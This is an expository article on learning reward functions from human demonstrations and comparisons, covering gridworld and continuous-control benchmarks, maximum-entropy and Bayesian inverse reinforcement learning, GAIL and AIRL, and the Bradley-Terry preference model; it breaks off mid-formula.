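# Learning reward functions from human demonstrations and comparisons in gridworlds and continuous control

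## The learning problem and the test tasks

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers an agent's goal from what people do or prefer. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment step by step, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. A designer usually writes the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what people want.

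A reward learner infers a reward function from demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations are recordings of a person or program doing the task. In a comparison, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Most experiments use tasks for which a designer has already written a reward function. The researchers hide this function from the learner and use it at the end to evaluate the result.

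### A small gridworld

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses a small one, an 8×4 grid with walls, lava, a goal and a waypoint. At each step the agent chooses to move in one of four directions or stay put, but 30% of the time it moves in a direction it did not choose. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 3. The waypoint traps the agent and gives a reward of 1 for the rest of the run, while lava traps it and gives 0.

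The process is a tuple $\langle S, A, P, P_0, R, \gamma \rangle$, in the notation that *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) uses for robot-arm tasks. $S$ is the set of states (the squares) and $A$ is the set of five actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, which includes the chance of slipping. $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $R(s,a)$ is the reward function, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

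A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy.

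The discount factor can change whether the agent prefers the waypoint or the goal. Suppose the agent never slips, the waypoint is two steps from the start and the goal is ten, and each gives its reward (1 for the waypoint, 3 for the goal) at every step from arrival onwards. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the value Hong and colleagues use, the waypoint gives a return of $0.98^2/(1-0.98) \approx 48$ and the goal gives $3 \times 0.98^{10}/(1-0.98) \approx 123$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the returns are 3.2 and 1.6, so the agent prefers the waypoint. The preference switches at about $\gamma = 0.87$. An observer who sees the agent settle at the waypoint therefore can't tell whether the goal has a low reward or the agent discounts future rewards heavily.

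Now suppose nine of the ten steps to the goal run beside lava, each with a 10% chance of falling in, so the agent arrives with probability $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. The expected return from heading for the goal drops from 123 to about 47.5, which makes the waypoint's safe 48 slightly better.

For a whole grid, a computer finds the best policy by value iteration. It starts from any guess at the values and applies the update

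$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

to every square, over and over, until the numbers stop changing. (Hong and colleagues use a softened version, because they model a person who takes better actions more often rather than always.)

### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

Behaviour cloning copies a demonstrator by training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, as one would train a classifier. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, point to two weaknesses. The policy drifts, because a small mistake takes it into a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to follow. And a policy trained only by imitation can't do better than its demonstrator, because it has no measure of how well the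 task is going.

Hong and colleagues give a different reason: one often doesn't know in advance where the agent will have to act. Suppose the lava is removed in the earlier example, where the demonstrator stops at the waypoint because lava lines the route to the goal. A clone still stops at the waypoint, while a planner that has the reward function (3 for the goal, 1 for the waypoint) reruns value iteration on the new map and walks to the goal. The same applies if the slipping changes or the agent starts in a corner of the grid that no demonstration covered.

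Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this portability is risky, because when a reward function is slightly wrong, the dynamics of some environments magnify the error. For example, a new map might let the agent stay forever on the one square whose reward the learner overestimated. They conclude that nobody can bound the resulting loss in performance without knowing the new environment.

Christiano and colleagues observe that comparisons also let people teach behaviour they can recognise but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

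### The test tasks

Papers in this literature often reuse the same few environments. In the gridworlds, the agent observes which square it is on and chooses among five moves. Hong and colleagues use three layouts, which differ in where the waypoint lies. Their learner is given everything about the task except the reward at the goal, so it has only one number to infer. It tries 64 candidate values between 1 and 4 and keeps the one that best explains the demonstrations.

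Lunar Lander is an old-fashioned video game in which a craft falls from the top of the screen and must land gently on a pad. The agent receives eight numbers: two coordinates, two velocities, the tilt and its rate of change, and whether each of the two legs touches the ground. In the discrete version it fires one of three engines or none; in the continuous version it sets two throttles. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used library of such tasks called Gymnasium, lists the scoring rules on its *Lunar Lander* page. The agent is rewarded for being close to the pad, slow and level, and gets 10 points for each leg on the ground. It loses 0.3 points for each frame it fires the main engine and 0.03 for each frame it fires a side engine. It loses 100 points for crashing and gains 100 for landing safely, and an episode that scores at least 200 points counts as a solution. Hong and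 colleagues vary the pad's horizontal position and treat it as the unknown.

Locomotion tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a flat two-legged runner, the agent observes 17 positions and velocities and sets the torque on six joints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the reward at each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared actions. Other bodies are much larger, such as the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, which has 348 observed values and 17 actions.

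The DeepMind Control Suite has similar bodies but more uniform scoring. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, keep nearly every reward between 0 and 1 and run each episode for 1,000 steps, so scores fall between 0 and 1,000 across tasks. Their walker earns reward for an upright torso, a minimum height and, in the walking and running tasks, forward speed. Their one-legged hopper earns reward for height and forward speed. *V-Simba* (2026) still treats the suite as a standard benchmark, with tasks ranging from 3 state dimensions and 1 action dimension to 223 and 38. It leaves out the easy group because those tasks are no longer very difficult.

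Manipulation tasks require contact with objects and are usually scored as success or failure. Meta-World has one simulated robot arm and 50 tasks, including closing a door, opening a drawer, and picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The agent receives the positions of the gripper and the objects, and it can move, open and close the gripper. During training, the agent receives rewards for partial progress at every step, such as reaching towards an object, grasping it and carrying it to the target in a pick-and-place task, but researchers report the share of attempts that succeed.

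Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 joints. In the version used in *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), most tasks add four to six degrees of freedom for moving the arm. Rajeswaran and colleagues built four tasks around the hand: carrying a ball to a target, turning a pen to a given orientation, unlatching and opening a door, and driving in a nail with a hammer. The agent sees the joint angles and the positions and orientations of the object and target, and it outputs a desired position for each joint. Each task has a simple success test, such as whether the nail is all the way into the board. The researchers collected 25 successful demonstrations per task, mostly from people wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset. People found it hard to turn a pen they couldn't feel, so the pen demonstrations came from a policy the researchers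 had trained on a hand-crafted reward. Adroit too remains in use. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), for instance, uses it with ten demonstrations instead of 25.

### Exact answers and trained ones

The gridworlds may look like toys beside a 24-joint hand, but they have a property that none of the larger tasks share: a computer can work out the right answer. Value iteration gives the best policy to any precision one likes. It is also possible to compute how often a policy visits each square. If $\rho$ is the starting distribution, the discounted visit frequencies $w$ satisfy

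$$w(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{a'} w(s')\,\pi(a' \mid s')\,P(s \mid s', a'),$$

which on an 8×4 grid is a set of at most 32 linear equations. Hong and colleagues solve it and skip the sampling of demonstrations altogether. Their gridworld results therefore contain no luck of the draw. If the inferred reward comes out wrong, the fault lies with the assumptions about the demonstrator.

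In Lunar Lander, positions, velocities and throttles vary continuously, so the optimal policy can't be computed exactly from a table. Hong and colleagues instead trained a neural-network policy for 600 episodes, until it landed on the pad with a high success rate, and then drew ten separate datasets of 10,000 observations each to get error bars. The policy appears to be near-optimal, but there is no known optimum to compare it with. Tassa and colleagues include one continuous domain whose optimum can be computed exactly, a chain of masses with a quadratic reward, but they leave it out of their benchmark set because its rewards and controls are unbounded.

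This matters a good deal for reading the results in continuous control. Suppose a researcher infers a reward function for the walker, trains a policy on it, and the walker falls over. The reward may be wrong. Or the reward may be fine, and the training may have got stuck, as it sometimes does on the designer's own reward function. The usual remedy is a control run: train the same algorithm on the benchmark reward and compare. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, the score on locomotion tasks is the average true return of the agent divided by the return that ordinary reinforcement learning reaches with the true reward. (On the Meta-World tasks it is the success rate.)

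A control run provides a comparison with another trained policy, which may fall short of the optimum. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robot tasks using 1,400 comparisons, answered by a program that consulted the true reward. These agents scored slightly higher on the true reward than agents trained on it directly. No policy can outscore the optimal one, so the direct training must have fallen short. Christiano and colleagues guessed that the learned reward gave better guidance during training. A ratio near 1 in such an experiment therefore shows that the learned reward worked about as well as the usual training, which doesn't establish that it is correct.

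### What the benchmark reward measures

When the labellers are real people, researchers cannot look up their reward functions to check the learner's estimate. People also answer slowly, so testing many algorithms with them takes a long time. B-Pref therefore simulates its labellers, using a benchmark reward to answer comparisons instantly and then to score the agent that learned from those answers.

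The true reward has to be hidden thoroughly, however. The robot tasks of 2017 came from OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium later replaced, and in several of them an episode ended when the robot fell over. Christiano and colleagues realised that this reveals part of the task, because an agent that receives any positive reward per step gains by staying upright, whatever the labellers think. They replaced the early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They also removed the penalty for large torques because a person watching a video can't see torque. The "true reward" in their robot experiments had therefore already been changed to fit what a human could judge.

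That edit raises a broader concern about benchmark rewards. Each is one designer's attempt to get a machine to do something, and it contains choices that have little to do with the task. Gymnasium's cheetah reward penalizes effort and keeps rising with speed. In the DeepMind suite, the cheetah's reward is $\max(0, \min(v/10, 1))$, where $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, so there is no penalty for effort and no gain from going faster than 10. In Lunar Lander, firing the main engine for 333 frames loses as many points as a crash. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* splits the same score into four parts (crash or landing, guidance, and two fuel penalties), which shows that someone had to choose their relative weights.

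Meta-World provides the clearest evidence that two reward functions can describe the same task and still differ greatly in how well an agent learns from them. At some point its maintainers replaced the original reward functions without documenting the change, while the tasks stayed the same. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, and the new one from 0 to 10. McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithms on both. On a set of ten tasks, the success rate of one method, PaCo, was 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new, while that of another, Soft Modularization, rose from 71.4% to 84.9%. For two methods that learn to adapt to new tasks, they report mostly no significant difference. A learner that perfectly reproduced the old Meta-World reward would therefore have recovered a function that is rather poor for training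 agents.

A high score also doesn't guarantee behaviour that a person would choose. Tassa and colleagues note that their humanoid can earn its reward by running backwards or sideways. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained only on hand-crafted rewards for the Adroit hand developed idiosyncratic strategies and coped badly with variations in the environment, while those that also used demonstrations moved more naturally. For the four-legged Ant, Christiano and colleagues told their labellers to put standing upright first and speed second. The agent trained on these human labels scored higher on the benchmark reward than the one trained on labels generated from that reward, apparently because the instruction to put standing upright first was better guidance than the benchmark's small posture bonus.

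Christiano and colleagues also taught the one-legged hopper to do backflips, from about 900 comparisons and in less than an hour. No benchmark reward for backflips existed, so they published videos instead of scores. They say cases like this one are where the method would be of practical use.

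## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from demonstrations and searching for a reward function that would explain them. Kalman studied a version of the problem in 1964, asking when a linear control system is optimal. Russell posed it for learning agents in 1998, and economists have inferred preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey work in both economics and machine learning and find that the two fields arrived at much the same equations.

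Behaviour cloning needs only recorded demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs the environment's dynamics or a simulator, and a human model, which links a reward function to the actions a person would take. Its advantage is that the inferred reward function still applies when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied too little for past behaviour to show what a cut would do. Economists inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the same people would do under a lower one.

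Many reward functions can make the same demonstrations optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. To narrow the choice, early methods required the demonstrations to earn more reward than every alternative by some margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that often no reward function can meet this requirement, because people act imperfectly and the learner's description of the task leaves things out. For example, a driver who takes one road nine days in ten and another on the tenth has demonstrated both, and no reward function can make each road clearly better than the other.

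### A demonstrator who usually picks the better option

The usual way out is to assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better actions are more likely but none is certain:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and at a very large $\beta$ the demonstrator nearly always picks the best action. With $\beta = 1$, an action is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one whose value is lower by 1, and about 20 times as likely as one whose value is lower by 3.

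Only differences in value affect the choice. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so we can't tell from demonstrations alone whether a person has strong preferences or chooses with little randomness. Researchers commonly fix $\beta$, which sets the scale of the inferred rewards.

A corridor with a single decision shows how the inference works. A waypoint lies one step away and gives a reward of 1. A goal lies three steps away in the other direction and gives an unknown reward $\theta$. Each reward comes once, on arrival, and the demonstrator commits to one destination at the start. If the discount is 0.9 for each step after the first, the goal is worth $0.9^2\,\theta = 0.81\,\theta$ at the moment of choosing. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of heading for the goal is

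$$p(\theta) = \frac{e^{0.81\theta}}{e^{0.81\theta} + e^{1}}.$$

Suppose that 8 of 10 demonstrations go to the goal. The probability of that record, or its likelihood, is proportional to $p^8(1-p)^2$, and it is highest when $p = 0.8$. The odds are then 4 to 1, which gives

$$0.81\,\theta - 1 = \ln 4 \approx 1.386, \qquad \theta \approx 2.95.$$

This answer is finite only because two of the ten demonstrations went to the waypoint. If all ten had gone to the goal, the likelihood would be $p^{10}$, which keeps rising as $\theta$ rises, so no finite reward would maximise it. A flawless demonstrator shows which option is better but not by how much. A search over candidates between 1 and 4, like the one Hong and colleagues use in their gridworlds, would then return 4 only because it is the largest candidate.

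The estimate also depends on the assumed $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the same ten demonstrations give $\theta \approx 2.09$, because a more reliable demonstrator needs a smaller difference in value to choose the goal that often.

### Several decisions in a row

In a grid, the demonstrator makes a choice at every step, so the value of the first move depends on the later choices. One option is to assume perfect choices from the second step onwards and use the optimal values from value iteration. This is slightly inconsistent, because the model includes a chance of error at every step, while the optimal values assume no errors after the current step.

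The soft Bellman equations remove the inconsistency:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a)).$$

Soft value iteration is the same as ordinary value iteration, except that a smooth function replaces the maximum over actions. The resulting policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$. As $\beta$ grows, the soft values approach the ordinary ones.

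At a finite $\beta$, a state with several good options is worth more than its best option alone. For example, two actions worth 5 each give a soft value of $5 + 0.69/\beta$. Machine-learning researchers usually read the extra amount as a bonus for acting randomly, added to the reward. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake, and they describe the economists' reading, in which the demonstrator has small private reasons for and against each action. These reasons change every time, and the demonstrator always takes the action that is best after accounting for them. The choices look noisy to an observer who can't see the reasons. Having more options helps the demonstrator because one of them is more likely to suit the moment. If the private reasons follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the two readings give identical equations.

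Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between soft and ordinary values with three routes from A to B that give equal reward. Route 3 separates from the others at the first junction, while routes 1 and 2 share a stretch of road and split later. Under ordinary values, both exits from the first junction are equally good, so the model sends half the drivers along route 3 and a quarter along each of the others. Under soft values, the shared stretch is twice as likely to be chosen as route 3 because it leads to two options, so each route gets a third of the drivers. Ziebart and colleagues consider the uneven split a defect because routes with the same reward should be equally likely, and the shares should be the same for the return trip from B to A.

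However, the soft model oddly predicts more traffic on a road if a mapmaker redraws its two lanes as separate routes, even though drivers gain nothing from the change.

### Fitting the reward to the demonstrations

For a whole set of demonstrations, the learner adds up the log-probability of every recorded action:

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

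where $\pi_\theta$ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for the reward function with parameters $\theta$. The chance of slipping also affects what ends up in the recordings, but it doesn't depend on the reward, so it drops out of the comparison between candidates.

With one unknown number, the learner can try many values and keep the best. With more unknowns it has to climb. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$. In a gridworld the features might record whether a square contains lava or lies next to a wall. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the slope of the average log-likelihood is

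$$\tilde{f} - \sum_s D_s\, f(s),$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average total of each feature along the demonstrations and $D_s$ is the number of times the current model expects the demonstrator to visit state $s$. If the demonstrations touch lava less often than the model predicts, the weight on lava goes down.

The same calculation works in the corridor, where the only unknown weight is on the discounted arrival at the goal. At the starting value $\theta = 1$, the model gives 45% of trips reaching the goal, so the predicted average discounted arrival is $0.81 \times 0.45 \approx 0.37$. The average in the demonstrations is higher, at $0.81 \times 0.8 \approx 0.65$, so $\theta$ rises until the two averages are equal, at $\theta = 2.95$.

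Each iteration of the full algorithm has a backward pass and a forward pass, followed by a weight update. The backward pass works back from the end of a long fixed horizon, computing how attractive each action is given everything that could follow, which yields a policy. The forward pass starts from the initial state and applies the policy and the transition probabilities step by step to compute the expected number of visits to each state, $D_s$. The learner then moves the weights along the gradient of the likelihood and repeats. If transitions are deterministic, the likelihood has no suboptimal local maxima where the search could get stuck.

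The name "maximum entropy" comes from a different derivation of the same model. Many probability distributions over paths have average feature totals that match the demonstrations, and most of them favour some paths for reasons the data don't support. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread. In a task without slipping, this distribution gives each path a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top f_{\text{path}})$, where $f_{\text{path}}$ contains the path's feature totals. The weights that make the totals match also maximise the likelihood.

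If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, two policies with the same average totals earn the same average return, whatever the true weights are. A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals therefore does as well as the demonstrator, even if it has inferred the wrong weights. Ziebart and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Abbeel and Ng. The guarantee does not extend to a new map, where a policy planned with the wrong weights may produce different totals.

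Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its predictions overlapped 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for a model using ordinary values and 72.4% for the estimated fastest route. The improvement over ordinary values is statistically significant but small.

The 2008 method can mispredict behaviour when actions sometimes slip. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness in the environment has little effect on behaviour, and weighted each path by how likely the environment made it as well as by its reward. Suppose one action gives 1 for certain and another gives 4 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The expected rewards are equal, but the 2008 formula gives the gamble a weight of $0.25\,e^4 + 0.75 \approx 14.4$ and the safe action a weight of $e \approx 2.7$, so it predicts that the demonstrator gambles 84% of the time. A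 learner using this formula would infer the wrong rewards from a person who is indifferent between the two. Rawat and Rust describe a correction that Ziebart and others published in 2010, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. It leads to the soft Bellman equations above, which predict an even split.

### One reward function or a distribution over them

Maximum-entropy inference returns a single reward function. In the corridor that conceals how little ten demonstrations can establish, since $\theta = 2$ and $\theta = 4$ each make the record about 60% as likely as the best estimate does. Ramachandran and Amir had proposed an alternative in 2007, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. The learner starts with a prior $p(R)$, its beliefs before seeing any demonstrations, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

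$$p(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid R)\, p(R),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. The result is called the posterior. Suppose that, in the corridor, $\theta$ must be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and all four are equally likely beforehand. The posterior then depends on the demonstrations as follows.

| Reward at the goal | 8 of 10 go to the goal | 80 of 100 go to the goal | 10 of 10 go to the goal |
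|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2 | 26% | under 1% | 3% |
| 3 | 44% | 99% | 24% |
| 4 | 27% | under 1% | 74% |

Ten times as much data in the same proportion leaves almost no uncertainty. When every demonstration goes to the goal, the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist. The posterior still does, but it favours values near the largest that the prior allows, and additional demonstrations of this kind would shift it further towards that limit.

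Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann-rational model with ordinary optimal values. There are far too many reward functions to list, so they sampled from the posterior by a random walk, which moves from one reward function to a slightly different one and spends more time where the posterior is high. Planning takes most of the computation, because the learner has to recompute the optimal values for every reward function it visits. As late as 2022, Hong and colleagues wrote that researchers preferred maximum-entropy methods in practice because these methods scaled better to large environments.

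Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of that planning by working backwards. Getting from a reward function to its optimal values takes a whole run of value iteration, but the way back is one subtraction:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Their method, QVIRL, therefore puts a probability distribution over the optimal values $Q^*$ and derives the distribution over rewards from it. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each action's value, along with a measure of how the values of different actions vary together. Training balances making the recorded actions likely against keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. QVIRL approximates the posterior with Gaussians, which makes it faster than the random walk but not exact.

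To measure how much the approximation degrades the results, Bajgar and colleagues ran QVIRL on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. If a posterior is well calibrated, its 90% intervals contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90% of states, compared with 89% for a slow sampling method used as the reference and 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100, planning with the average reward under QVIRL's posterior scored 71 on the true reward, against 75 for the reference.

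The simulated demonstrators in these gridworlds were themselves Boltzmann-rational, with $\beta = 2$, so the good calibration shows that the arithmetic works when the human model is correct.

In Lunar Lander, QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, though all of them reached it with 15. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from the raw screen, which no earlier Bayesian method had done. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that returns a single estimate. Both differences are within the margin of error.

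Since the scores are so similar, the extra machinery is worth using only if its uncertainty estimates are useful. One use is to collect demonstrations where uncertainty is highest. In Lunar Lander, choosing the starting states this way clearly beat choosing them at random. Another use is to plan cautiously, by maximising the average return over the worst tenth of plausible rewards. This helped less in the gridworlds, where QVIRL's cautious policy raised the worst-tenth score only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the score on the true reward from 71 to 67.

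### Training a discriminator in continuous control

The forward and backward passes need a list of all states and the probability of every transition, which are unavailable in the 17-dimensional cheetah task. The learner can still estimate which states a policy visits by running it in the simulator. However, the maximum-entropy gradient depends on which states the best soft policy for the current reward visits, and training that policy from scratch after each small reward change would take far too long. Guided cost learning (Finn et al., 2016) represents the reward with a neural network, trains the policy only briefly between reward updates, and reweights the sampled trajectories to correct for the unfinished training.

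Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took a more direct route, known as GAIL. They added a discriminator, a classifier that receives a state and an action and outputs the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from the demonstrator rather than the agent. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) lays out the training loop:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
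2. Adjust the discriminator so that it better separates these trajectories from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the reward, with a small bonus for randomness.
4. Repeat.

The agent receives a higher reward for state-action pairs that resemble the demonstrator's, so over many rounds its behaviour moves towards the demonstrations. Unlike a policy trained by behavioural cloning, the agent trains by acting in the simulator. If it drifts into a state the demonstrator never visited, the discriminator gives a low reward there, and the agent learns to avoid or leave that state.

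Two formulas for turning $D$ into a reward dominate the literature. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, write them as

$$r_{\text{GAIL}} = -\log(1 - D), \qquad r_{\text{AIRL}} = \log D - \log(1 - D).$$

Ho and Ermon instead define $D$ as the probability that the pair came from the agent, so their formula looks different but gives the same reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

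At $D = 0.9$ the GAIL and AIRL formulas give similar rewards, 2.30 and 2.20, but at $D = 0.1$ they give 0.11 and −2.20. The GAIL reward is never negative, so an agent gains by prolonging the episode even if it behaves nothing like the demonstrator. In tasks where falling over ends the episode, this acts as a hidden bonus for staying upright, much like the one Christiano and colleagues removed from their robot tasks. Orsini and colleagues found that the GAIL formula did much better than the others in such tasks, but the advantage disappeared when they corrected for episode length. They suspect that this bias, more than imitation, drove much of the learning. With the correction, the AIRL formula did best on demonstrations from trained policies, but not on those from people.

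### Which of the two gives a reusable reward

Ho and Ermon set out to extract a policy directly from the demonstrations, without first recovering a reward function. GAIL's reward is a training signal that changes from round to round and loses its content as training succeeds. For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ measure how often the demonstrator and the agent take action $a$ in state $s$. Once the agent matches the demonstrator, $D^*$ is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns 0.69. Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function, because a new agent could learn nothing from a constant.

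They designed AIRL to yield a reward function that one can reuse. The trick is to build the agent's own policy into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The network learns only $f$, while $\pi(a \mid s)$ comes from the current agent. Substituting this discriminator into the AIRL formula gives $r_{\text{AIRL}} = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the learned function plus a bonus for unlikely actions. The average bonus is the policy's entropy, so the agent is solving the soft problem from the start of this section with $f$ as its reward. When the agent matches the demonstrator, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but here that implies $f(s,a) = \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. $f$ therefore still holds information about that policy even though $D$ is constant.

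That information isn't enough to predict what the demonstrator would do if the environment changed, though. In the corridor, $f$ would be $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for choosing the goal and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for choosing the waypoint. If the goal moved from 3 steps away to 20, an agent trained on these two numbers would still choose it 80% of the time, because they are the log-probabilities of the old choice. With the inferred reward, the prediction changes. The goal's reward of 2.95, discounted over the longer distance, is worth only 0.40 against the waypoint's 1, so the model predicts that the demonstrator would now choose the goal about 35% of the time.

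Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is a reward that depends only on the current state. The terms in $h$ are potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. Such shaping is one reason that different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The function $h$ is meant to absorb the value of what comes later, so that $g$ contains only the reward for the current state. After training, one discards $h$ and trains a new agent on $g$.

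Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a further technical condition. This guarantee doesn't cover several standard test tasks. In the gridworld of Hong and colleagues, the agent can slip, Half Cheetah's reward penalizes the agent's actions, and Lunar Lander's penalizes firing the engines. Rawat and Rust note that when rewards depend on actions, the split is no longer unique, because a change in $g$ can offset a change in $h$. Making it unique requires outside information, such as an action whose reward is already known.

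In experiments, AIRL learned a reusable reward at least some of the time. Fu and colleagues took demonstrations from policies trained on a reward function hidden from the learner. In one test, which Rawat and Rust recount, they disabled two of the four-legged ant's legs after training. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while an agent trained from scratch on AIRL's reward found a new way to crawl.

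On unchanged tasks, Fu and colleagues found that AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL. The larger comparison by Orsini and colleagues suggests that making the reward reusable may worsen imitation. In their experiments, building the agent's policy into the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly hurt performance, and they recommend a plain network instead. They scored imitation in the environment where the demonstrations came from, so their result doesn't show how well AIRL's reward carries over to a new one.

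## Inferring a reward from comparisons

With comparisons, people don't have to demonstrate the task, but each answer provides at most about one bit of information, while a demonstration records an action at every step. The learner also needs a different model of the human, one that describes how people choose answers instead of actions.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The two clips that a labeller compares are segments, or short stretches of trajectory. Most researchers assume that the labeller is Boltzmann-rational with just these two options, and that the value of each option is the total reward along the segment. If $\hat r$ is the learner's estimate of the reward function, the predicted probability of picking segment 1 is

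$$\hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Statisticians call this formula the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper. If the two totals are 5 and 4, the labeller picks the better segment with probability $e^5/(e^5+e^4) \approx 0.73$. As with demonstrations, the probability depends only on the difference between the totals, and fixing the rationality coefficient at 1 sets the scale of the rewards.

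Christiano and colleagues liken the totals to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. As in chess, the model makes predictions for pairs nobody has compared. Suppose labellers pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. A's total is then 1 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. That puts A 3 ahead of C, so labellers should pick A over C 95% of the time.

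To fit the reward function, the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[ \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1-p) \big],$$

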